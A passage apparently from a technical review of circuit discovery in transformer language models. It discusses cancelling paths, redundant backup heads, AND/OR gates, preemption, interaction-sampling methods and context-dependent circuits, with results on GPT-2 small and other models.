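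Neither remedy makes cancelling paths visible in general. Both are designed to find components with a sizeable total effect that the gradient misses. If the paths cancel exactly, the total effect is zero, so even a perfect estimate will score the component at zero.

### Whether causal faithfulness fails

A transformer violates causal faithfulness in the literal sense, because its activations determine one another. For ablation experiments, the natural counterpart is the assumption that any component with an active path to the output also has a total effect. Exact cancellation violates this assumption, but partial cancellation violates only the analogue of strong faithfulness, which requires effects to exceed some minimum size. For example, if compensation restores 70% of the logit lost to an ablation, an experimenter with exact measurements and no threshold would still find the component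 from the remaining 30%.

Every circuit discovery method has a minimum effect size for keeping a component, whether it is set by ACDC's threshold or by a limit on the number of edges. Suppose the threshold is 0.02. If a head has a direct effect of 0.05 and compensation cancels 70% of it, the total effect is 0.015 and the search discards the head. The search keeps a head with a direct effect of 0.03 and no compensation, even though its direct effect is smaller. Collecting more prompts will not help, since 0.015 is the correct total effect.

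Rushing and Nanda think the practical damage is limited, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they would still be found even if their measured effects were much smaller. This is reasonable for the highest-ranked components, but less reassuring for those near the threshold or on narrow tasks such as IOI, where removing all three name movers reduces performance so little. The average effect can also be near zero when compensation overshoots on some prompts and falls short on others, even though few individual prompts show an exact cancellation.

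The measure-zero argument does little to rule out cancellation here, because training sets the weights. A head such as 10.7 adjusts its suppression to whatever the earlier heads predict, so changing the strength of the prediction does not end the opposition. Andersen describes organisms whose mechanisms similarly keep their balance when conditions change. But head 10.7 cancels the name movers only partly, reducing the model's confidence in Mary without changing its top answer.

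### Measuring one path at a time

Path patching avoids this problem by holding the opposing path fixed. In the opening example, changing only what P sends to the output lowers the logit by x, and changing only what P sends to N raises it by 0.7x. Ablating P changes both paths at once, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the name movers.

Removing single edges, as ACDC does, gives the same protection at the last step. Cutting the edge from a name mover to the output leaves the input to head 10.7 intact, so 10.7 keeps suppressing Mary. The protection is weaker for earlier edges. Cutting an edge into a name mover changes everything the name mover sends out, so the measured effect again includes the response of 10.7.

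McDougall and colleagues used path patching on head 10.7. Ablating this head leaves a prediction unsuppressed, and head 11.10, which does the same job one layer later, then suppresses that prediction more. When they ablated only the indirect paths of 10.7 and left its direct path intact, head 11.10 no longer received the signal that 10.7 had already suppressed the token, so both heads suppressed it. Restoring the connection between the two heads removed about half of the resulting increase in loss but, oddly, made little difference to the KL divergence.

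The same connection explains the curved response of head 11.10 in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment. When they swapped the name movers' signals, head 10.7 absorbed most of the change before it could reach 11.10. When they also held 10.7 at its swapped value, the response of 11.10 became a straight line and its slope nearly quadrupled.

In both cases the researchers already knew which path to examine. A layer-9 head in GPT-2 small has 2 × 26² = 1,352 paths to the output, since a path can go through or skip each later MLP and can pass through at most one head in each later layer. A head in layer 0 has 2 × 26¹¹, or about 7 × 10¹⁵. Nobody can patch that many paths separately, and because the network is nonlinear, their individual effects would not add up to the total effect.

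## Redundant components and the need for joint ablations

Path patching exposes two cancelling paths by changing one of them while holding the other fixed. With redundant components, holding the other one fixed is exactly what hides the effect. Suppose that components P and Q both have the value 1, and that ablation sets a component to 0. They can cancel each other, or either one can be enough by itself:

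| Ablated | Cancellation: Y = 1 + P − Q | Redundancy: Y = max(P, Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| P | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 1 |
| P and Q | 1 | 0 |

If the effects of two components P and Q cancel, ablating either one changes the output, but ablating both does not. If P and Q are redundant, only ablating both changes the output.

Ye (2026) reports in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* that, in ten small transformers trained to sort, ablating a single component from a chosen group lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating the whole group lowered it by 43.8. A group of 14 components with independent effects would also produce this 14-fold ratio, so the ratio doesn't prove redundancy. Better evidence comes from a network in which single ablations slightly raised accuracy on average, while the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero.

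### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways inputs can combine at a component. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate responds more strongly the more inputs it has.

Every component of a transformer receives a sum, so the type of gate depends on what B does with that sum. With $x = A_1 + A_2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, simple versions of the three gates are

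$$B_{\text{AND}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad B_{\text{OR}} = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x), \qquad B_{\text{ADDER}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

Noising starts with both inputs active and switches one off. Denoising starts with neither active and switches one on.

| | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| B with both inputs active | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B with one input active | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B with neither active | 0 | 0 | 0 |
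| Change from noising one input | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Change from denoising one input | 0 | +1 | +1 |

Noising and denoising therefore both recover complete ADDER gates, but of the two, only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates. Heimersheim and Nanda had already noticed this asymmetry for single patches, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues worked out its consequences for whole circuits and discovery algorithms.

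Most algorithms use noising. Given an OR gate, ACDC first cuts the edge from $A_1$. This doesn't change the output, so ACDC leaves that edge out. The edge from $A_2$ is now the only one left, so cutting it does change the output, and ACDC keeps it. With the opposite search order, ACDC would keep the edge from $A_1$ instead. Edge Pruning also keeps one of the two, depending on how the mask is initialized. EAP keeps neither, because it scores each edge with all the others in place, and the OR function is flat at $x = 2$.

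EAP-IG should avoid this problem in the toy model. If both inputs grow linearly with the embeddings, it evaluates the slope at five points, $x$ = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The OR function has a slope of 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so each edge gets a score of size 0.4.

### One edge from each OR gate

The smallest circuit that is as faithful as possible contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate. Suppose $B_1$ is an AND gate fed by $A_1$ and $A_2$, $B_2$ is an OR gate fed by $A_3$ and $A_4$, and C adds $B_1$ and $B_2$. Five of the graph's six edges are enough to keep C at its full value of 2, since the edge from either $A_3$ or $A_4$ can be removed. A network with ten such OR gates would have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, equally small and equally faithful circuits.

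Chen, Zhu and colleagues state a mirror-image result for completeness, which they measure by how much removing the circuit damages the behaviour. The smallest complete circuit has every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge of each AND gate. This is correct for a single gate, and their analysis assumes that each gate feeds the output directly. The result fails in the six-edge example, where cutting the two edges into C is enough to reduce C to 0. A small set of edges can therefore be a bottleneck for the behaviour without containing the components that compute it.

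To find gates in GPT-2 small, they ran each discovery method with noising and again with denoising. They classified edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. They then removed edges on the IOI task and measured how much of the receiver's effect on the output remained, in KL divergence:

| Edges kept | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
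| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| One | 0.02–0.04 | 0.27 | 0.32–0.36 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers closely match the truth tables. The gates also fit the known IOI circuit. OR gates almost always joined heads of the same type, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, and AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

The classification has two weaknesses. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, it includes ADDER edges that the denoising one lacks, and the method misclassifies these as AND edges. The researchers therefore kept the two circuits the same size. An XOR gate, which responds when exactly one input is active, changes under both noising and denoising, so the method would misclassify it as an ADDER.

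Combining noising and denoising produced circuits that were about as faithful as those found by noising alone, and removing them did more damage. With 500 edges on IOI, accuracy after removing the EAP circuit was 0.61 when the circuit was found by noising alone and 0.38 when it was found using both. For ACDC, the corresponding accuracies differed little, at 0.53 and 0.51. Denoising alone gave 0.41 for EAP and 0.51 for ACDC, so it accounts for nearly all the gain.

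The combined method also produced circuits that agreed more across random seeds, as expected if OR gates had caused the variation. But for Edge Pruning it averages two masks, which would reduce random variation anyway.

### Redundancy as an interaction

Real components rarely behave like perfect gates, so a graded measure is useful. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, take the effect of noising a component and subtract the effect of denoising it. If $Y$ is the output on the clean prompt, $Y'$ the output on the corrupted one, and $Y_{\text{noise}}$ and $Y_{\text{denoise}}$ the outputs after the two patches, the interaction is

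$$\mathrm{INT} = (Y - Y_{\text{noise}}) - (Y_{\text{denoise}} - Y').$$

For an input to the gates above, this quantity is +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for ADDER. It is zero whenever the rest of the network responds linearly, and the distance between the activations on the two prompts limits its size.

In the IOI circuit, denoising name mover 9.9 raises the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Noising it lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, so the interaction is −2.281. Four of the backup name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. By contrast, all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one does by denoising.

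A negative interaction suggests that something else can stand in for a head, but doesn't identify what. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could tell which heads backed up the name movers only by ablating all the name movers jointly. Three of those four backups had looked redundant by the interaction measure, but their effects hardly changed under the joint ablation. Backup head 10.2 had an interaction of only −0.07 in the intact model, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated.

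### Overdetermination and preemption

Redundancy is a standard puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, the rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. On the simplest counterfactual theory, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. The bottle would have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so on this theory neither rock is a cause.

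*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) points out that single ablations apply this theory to neural networks and so miss the same kinds of causes. The bottle example is a case of overdetermination, in which several causes are active at once and each is sufficient. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Backup heads are the usual example of preemption in language models.

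Overdetermination corresponds to an OR gate, and denoising can reveal it. Preemption can defeat both kinds of patching. Let X be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and suppose that

$$A = X, \qquad B = X(1 - A), \qquad Y = A + B.$$

B is a backup component that A suppresses. On the clean prompt, A is 1, B is 0 and the output Y is 1. Noising A activates B, so Y stays at 1. Noising B replaces 0 with 0, so Y also stays at 1. Denoising A raises Y from 0 to 1, but denoising B again replaces 0 with 0 and leaves Y at 0. Patching B alone therefore never changes the output, but ablating B when A is already ablated lowers Y from 1 to 0.

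Mueller recommends also injecting high activations into inactive components. This would find B, but also any component that can raise Y when forced to an unusual value, even if it never does so without intervention.

In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and thought that several causes of one effect would usually add up, so each could still be detected. The OR gates that Chen, Zhu and colleagues measured look like good candidates for overdetermination, since removing one edge reduced the effect only from 0.28 to 0.27.

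### Removing the primary components first

Preemption is easier to search for than overdetermination, because a researcher who knows the primary components can ablate them and see what becomes important. Gong and colleagues turned this into a method called conditional co-ablation. For a primary set $S$ and any other component $u$, the score is

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\big),$$

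where $z_M$ is the vector of logits with the components in $M$ ablated. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. Subtracting the second term removes whatever importance $u$ already had.

If three name movers form the primary set, 141 other heads remain in GPT-2 small, so the method needs 2 × 141 + 2 = 284 passes over the prompts. This took about six seconds. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the method took six minutes.

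The order of removal matters in the IOI circuit because the effect of ablating one group of heads depends on whether the other is intact. Ablating the eight backup heads lowered the logit difference by 0.30, about as much as ablating the three name movers. Ablating all 11 heads together lowered it by 1.30, more than twice the sum of the separate effects.

Conditional co-ablation ranked a random backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the name movers, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on the amount of damage. The ranking was less accurate at the top, with only four of the eight backups among the first eight heads.

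The benchmark favours this method, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups in much the same way. A better test is what happens without such labels. Gong and colleagues took the four strongest induction heads in each of eight other models as the primary set and let each method choose ten more. This table compares the damage from removing all 14 heads with the damage when the other ten are random:

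| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Single ablation | AtP\* with GradDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 |
| Average over model families | 6.70 | 4.20 | 6.86 |

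Conditional co-ablation beat random choice in every model but did slightly worse on average than AtP\*, which uses only the intact model. Most of the heads that mattered here were therefore probably not dormant. The method has a clear advantage when backup heads are hidden, but the IOI circuit is so far the only labelled example of this.

### All 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons

A researcher can test every subset of a small enough group. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for groups of 12 MLP neurons, each of which has $2^{12}$ = 4,096 subsets.

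One experiment used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. The answer counts as flipped if Simba's logit then exceeds Scar's.

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons flip the answer | Smallest subset that flips it | Questions with two disjoint flipping subsets |
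|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Twelve randomly chosen neurons never flipped the answer. Most neurons in the selected group were usually unnecessary. For 17 of the 28 questions where the full group flipped the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip it alone.

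These alternatives are different ways to break the original answer, whereas the redundant inputs to an OR gate are different ways to preserve it. They can also arise when every neuron acts independently. Suppose Scar leads by 2 and each of four neurons reduces the lead by 1.1. Any two of them flip the answer, so the four neurons form two disjoint pairs. Yavuz's data fit this account fairly well, since the rescaled sum of the single-neuron effects explained 84–90% of the variance across subsets in the median question.

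The account also explains why alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the lead was below 4 logits, but only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data. The selection also favoured neurons with strong individual effects, so it would tend to miss neurons that matter only in combination.

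In the other experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two capital cities. Zero-ablating 12 selected neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while ablating random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations barely varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. The model relied on this nearly constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about the particular question. Checking more subsets would not have revealed this, because the result depends on the replacement values.

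### Counting the experiments

Suppose a behaviour survives unless $k$ particular components all go at once. An experiment that ablates $k$ components tests one such set, so with $N$ components the worst case takes

$$\binom{N}{k} = \frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}$$

experiments. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the numbers are:

| Heads that must all go | Sets to test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 10,296 |
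| 3 | 487,344 |
| 4 | 17,178,876 |
| 11 | about 9 × 10¹⁵ |

The last row is for sets as large as the group of name movers and backups. Testing every set of any size would take $2^{144}$ experiments, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

Eight experiments are enough in principle to recover the graph of all 156 heads and MLPs, but the graph does not show how a component combines its inputs. AND, OR and ADDER gates all have the same arrows, $A_1 \to B \leftarrow A_2$, and differ only in the function at B. An experiment in causal discovery also provides more information than an ablation. It runs through many combinations of values and gives every resulting independence, whereas one ablation sets a single combination and the researcher usually records one number. Filling in the truth table for $k$ inputs takes $2^k$ such combinations.

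If removing more components could only do more damage, larger ablations would reduce the number of tests needed. Ablating half the heads would test every pair among them, and 40 random halves would have about a 90% chance of covering all 10,296 pairs. However, any half is likely to include heads that the behaviour needs individually, and removing those would hide the effect of removing a redundant pair.

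Ablating more components does not always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit with outputs from prompts with unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads supported the right answer when the circuit was intact, but switched to supporting the wrong one when the circuit's outputs were replaced.

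Conditional co-ablation keeps the number of runs low by measuring only a component's total interaction with a removed set $S$. The change in the component's effect after removing $S$ equals the sum of all its interactions with members of $S$, in pairs, triples or larger groups. Two runs per candidate are enough to compute this sum, but not to identify which members of $S$ are involved, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

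### Sampling and sparse interactions

Another way to reduce the number of experiments is to ablate random sets of components and fit a model to the results. In a two-way OR gate, removing one input matters only when the other is absent. If each component has a 50% chance of removal, this happens in half the samples, so even a simple regression can find both inputs. In a $k$-way OR gate, the other $k - 1$ inputs must all be absent, which happens in $1/2^{k-1}$ of the samples, or one in 1,024 for a group of 11.

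To find interactions as well, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the output as a sum of contributions from sets of components. If $f(S)$ is the output when only the $n$-component model's subset $S$ remains, the contribution of a set $T$ is

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} f(S).$$

Computing this directly takes $2^n$ runs. SPEX assumes that only a few contributions are large and that these involve small sets, so it can recover them from far fewer runs. With 100 features, it needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five features.

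Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this about tenfold by also assuming that a large interaction usually comes with large interactions among its subsets. They fit decision trees to the results of random removals and read the interactions from the trees. Their tests used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ samples, which would be about 2,000 to 8,300 for 144 heads. This scaling is a rule of thumb borrowed from a related theory, so there is no guarantee that it gives enough samples.

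Most of their evidence comes from removing words or image patches from the input, but they also applied the method to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Accounting for interactions let them prune more heads than a linear regression did.

The sparsity assumption is reasonable for redundancy between two or three components but poor for large groups. In a $k$-way OR gate, every non-empty set of inputs has a contribution of $-1/2^k$. A group of 11 therefore has 2,047 equally small contributions instead of a few large ones.

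*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that ignores interactions and estimates only individual effects. With 300 runs, it searched all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B for the five most important to mathematics. Ablating them hurt accuracy about as much as ablating five heads that ProxySPEX had found with 500 runs in a search of only 96 heads. However, the original ProxySPEX experiments used 5,000 runs for each group of three layers, so the comparison gave it a tenth of the usual number. Finding a few strong heads is also much easier than finding redundant ones. If each head has a 50% chance of removal, 300 runs will probably not include one in which a given member of an 11-way OR gate makes a difference.

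## Circuits that change with the input

Backup heads matter only when other heads are missing, but some components matter only on certain inputs, even in an intact network. The term for this in causal discovery is context-specific independence, and a switch is the simplest case.

### A switch in a causal graph

Suppose that S decides which of two causes reaches Y:

$$Y = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } S = 1 \\ B & \text{if } S = 0. \end{cases}$$

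Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (1996), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, call such a Y a multiplexer and give a general definition. Two variables V and W are independent given Z in the context C = c if

$$P(V \mid W, Z, C = c) = P(V \mid Z, C = c)$$

for all values of W and Z that can occur in that context. Ordinary conditional independence requires this for every value of C. In the example, Y is independent of B given A when S is 1, but not when S is 0.

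A DAG needs an arrow from B to Y if B affects Y in any context, so this graph has arrows into Y from A, B and S. Suppose these three causes are independent, and A, B and S equal 1 with probabilities 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. The PC algorithm then recovers every arrow and its direction, and no other graph is Markov equivalent to this one. But PC would return the same graph for Y = A + B + S, where all three causes always affect Y, so a researcher can identify the whole graph without discovering the switch.

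The data do contain a trace of it. Conditioning on the collider Y should make A and B dependent, but they are independent given Y and S together, because only one of them affects Y in each context. This independence violates causal faithfulness. PC still recovers the right graph because it finds A and B independent before it conditions on anything.

Boutilier and colleagues call an arrow vacuous in a context where it has no effect. To find the independences that hold in that context, they delete the vacuous arrows and apply d-separation to the remaining graph.

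### Graphs that record the context

*Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Pensar, Nyman and colleagues, 2013) adds this information to the graph. Each arrow gets a label listing the values of the other parents for which the arrow has no effect. In the example, the arrow from A is labeled S = 0 and the arrow from B is labeled S = 1. The arrow from S is labeled A = B, since the switch makes no difference when both causes have the same value.

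They illustrate this with a 1996 example from Dan Geiger and David Heckerman, in which a guard watches workers, visitors and spies approach a building. Spies always wear badges and visitors never do, but among workers, women wear them more often than men. The arrow from gender to badge therefore gets the label "spy or visitor", and the number of free parameters falls from 11 to 9.

*Bayesian Causal Effect Estimation for Categorical Data using Staged Tree Models* (2025) describes the staged tree, which has a branch for each context. If the tree splits on S, A and B in turn, eight branches lead to Y. Branches that give Y the same distribution form a stage, and the switch has two stages of four branches each. A third option, the multinet, uses a separate network for each context. *Contextual Weak Independence in Bayesian Networks* (2013) explains that the observed context determines which network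 to use.

Observational data remain ambiguous under these richer models. Pensar and colleagues generalise Markov equivalence to labelled graphs, and *Context-Specific Causal Discovery for Categorical Data Using Staged Trees* (Leonelli, 2021) gives a graphical description of the equivalence class of a staged tree. Learning a separate graph for each context can lose information. The pooled data determine the direction of the arrow between A and Y, but in the data where S is 1, A and Y are adjacent and B is unconnected, so no collider remains to orient the arrow.

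The researcher also has to have measured S. Otherwise the first task is to work out which observations belong together.

### Switches in a transformer

The direction of the arrows is no problem in a transformer, but switches are everywhere. An attention head at position $t$ adds

$$W_O \sum_{t' \le t} a_{t,t'}\, v_{t'}, \qquad a_{t,\cdot} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_t K_t^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

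where $v_{t'}$ is the value vector at position $t'$, $q_t$ is the query, $K_t$ contains the keys up to position $t$, $d_k$ is the length of a key and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. If two positions have scores of 5 and 0 before the softmax, their weights are 0.993 and 0.007, so the head copies almost entirely from the first. A prompt that reverses the scores makes it copy from the second.

This is a soft multiplexer, with the queries and keys acting as S. No attention weight is exactly zero, so the independence is only approximate. Each position also supplies its own key, so a large enough change at an ignored position can make the head attend to it.

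MLP neurons can act as switches too. If the variables are 0 or 1, two ReLU neurons reproduce the example exactly:

$$Y = \mathrm{ReLU}(A + S - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(B - S).$$

When S is 1, the second neuron outputs 0 whatever B is. When S is 0, the first neuron does the same for A.

### Averaging over two kinds of prompt

Most circuit discovery methods average an edge's score over a dataset. Suppose that one type of prompt sets S to 1 and another sets it to 0. Cutting the edge in use lowers the metric from 1 to 0, and cutting the other edge does nothing. A method that keeps edges with an average score of at least 0.2 gives these results:

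| Share of prompts with S = 1 | Score of A's edge | Score of B's edge | Circuit | Faithfulness overall | Faithfulness when S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both edges | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | A's edge only | 0.9 | 0 |

With an even split, the circuit is the union of two mechanisms, although no prompt uses both. With the uneven split, the circuit misses the rarer mechanism but still scores above the 0.85 that Hanna and colleagues aimed for. The network is the same in both rows, so the estimand is defined partly by the mix of prompts in the dataset.

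Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found both outcomes in real models. They mixed addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. EAP-IG selected 5% of the edges of Llama 3.1 8B, with these faithfulness scores:

| Prompts used for discovery | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
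|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, so its scores don't show that it combines two mechanisms. This becomes clear when its edges are compared with those of the single-task circuits. 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and just 2% were in neither.

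When the researchers used plain EAP on the same mixture, the circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding. It had largely lost the entity-binding mechanism despite the even split, perhaps because the edges for addition had larger attribution scores. In a different mixture on GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a dedicated IOI circuit once IOI made up 30% of the prompts.

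### Positions as contexts

Averaging can also hide differences within a single prompt. Many automated methods add up an edge's scores over all token positions, then include the edge everywhere or nowhere. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this causes. First, positive and negative scores can cancel, so an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another ranks below one that scores 1 and 3. Second, an edge that matters at only one position, with a score of 2, ranks below one that scores 1.5 at both.

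They measured the first error on IOI in GPT-2 small by comparing rankings with and without cancellation across positions. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% for lists made by the same method from different samples of prompts. The second error had an effect of about the same size.

The PEAP method gives each component a separate node at every position. It scores edges between positions by replacing one query, key or value with its corrupted version, recomputing the head's output, and multiplying the change by the gradient.

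Token positions correspond across prompts only if all the prompts have the same structure, so Haklay and colleagues group tokens into spans with a common role. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" can both be the subject of a Greater-Than prompt. A language model can write the schemas that define these spans, and it did better when it was given the tokens that most influenced the model under study. With this information, it separated the first two digits of the start year from the last two, as a human-designed schema did, instead of putting all four in one span.

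On Greater-Than, PEAP's circuits matched the faithfulness of circuits that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Much of the reduction comes from PEAP not having to include each edge at every position. The method still returns one circuit per dataset, and the spans must come in the same order in every prompt. Sentences that begin "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" therefore cannot share a schema that labels the names as indirect object and subject.

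### One circuit per prompt

This difference in name order matters in GPT-2 small. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) built 3,000 IOI prompts from 15 sentence templates, half with the indirect object first and half with the subject first. They then traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly.

Their method, ACC++, asks why a head attends from one token to another. The attention score before the softmax is

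$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s, \qquad \Omega = W_Q W_K^\top = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top,$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two tokens and the last sum is the singular value decomposition of $\Omega$. Each stream is a sum of component outputs, so the score splits into terms for one component writing in one direction. ACC++ removes the most influential terms until the attention weight falls below a threshold, and calls the removed terms signals. It then repeats the process for the heads that wrote them. In the switch example, this would explain how S gets its value. One forward pass is enough for the whole trace, which in GPT-2 small had 154 edges on average.

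Franco and colleagues used the Jaccard distance to measure how much two circuits differ. The distance is 1 minus the fraction of all elements in the two circuits that appear in both, where each element is an edge paired with a direction. When they clustered the circuits, GPT-2 small's split cleanly by name order, Pythia-160M's grouped by wording, and Gemma-2 2B's had no sharp divisions.

Name mover 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2's clusters but receives different signals in each. When the indirect object comes second, four heads mark it with a signal that, according to an automated description, indicates the second item in a parallel pair. When the indirect object comes first, this cue would pick out the wrong name, and 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The descriptions are only suggestive, because language models wrote and graded them. By the researchers' test, 63% of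 signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma were interpretable.

The clusters also reflect attention more than answers, because ACC++ selects signals for their effect on attention weights. Rai and colleagues scored circuits by the output, so their results provide a check. On prompts with the indirect object first, the circuit found on the other name order scored 0.55, close to the 0.59 of the circuit found on those prompts. On prompts with the other order, the indirect-object-first circuit scored 0.52, compared with 0.85 for the circuit found on those prompts. One set of edges can therefore work for both orders, even if the signals on those edges differ.

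### One circuit per group of prompts

Rai and colleagues extended this test to 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as two names versus three, or active versus passive sentences. In each pair, they found a circuit for each variant and evaluated it on the other. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the target variant's own circuit by more than the variation from resampling the test prompts.

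Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for seven. Three of these seven, one for each of the three models, came from replacing the names in IOI with "Person X" and "Person Y". None of the seven involved addition or sequence completion.

The one-way failures are harder to interpret, because one circuit may contain the other's mechanism and more, or the two may only partly overlap. The median Jaccard similarity for these pairs was 0.55, close to the 0.58 for circuits from two halves of the same variant. The seven two-way failures had similarities between 0.30 and 0.48.

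These tests require a researcher to guess in advance which prompts might differ. Data-driven circuit discovery, which Rai and colleagues propose, looks for the groups first:

1. Use EAP-IG to score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these sets to 20 dimensions and cluster the prompts.
4. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each cluster.

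On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion in GPT-2 small, the method found seven clusters, none of which contained both tasks. It also mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs with two-way failures. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. Within tasks, the researchers made clustering easier by setting the number of clusters to the number of variants. The method is good at proposing groups when the mechanisms differ greatly, but the groups still need testing.

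### Components and neurons

How much a circuit seems to change also depends on the size of its parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of nodes. They defined each task's circuit as the nodes kept for at least half of its prompts.

They measured consistency as the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity, they compared the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit with what it loses when they ablate another task's. With EAP-IG, the results were:

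| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median consistency | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were stable but almost interchangeable between tasks. Ablating a neuron circuit usually damaged its own task much more than other tasks, although ablating the IOI neuron circuit left IOI accuracy unchanged. Few neurons recurred in these circuits from prompt to prompt.

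A stable circuit of large components is weak evidence of a stable mechanism. In the Gemma 2 models, more than 93% of the nodes in these circuits were MLP blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so it can appear in every prompt's circuit even if different neurons inside it affect the output for different prompts.

The instability of neuron circuits is not conclusive either, because some of it may be noise in the scores. Li and Subramani repeated the study with RelP and found the same contrast, but RelP and EAP-IG often chose different components. Changing the method altered a circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

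### Attribution graphs

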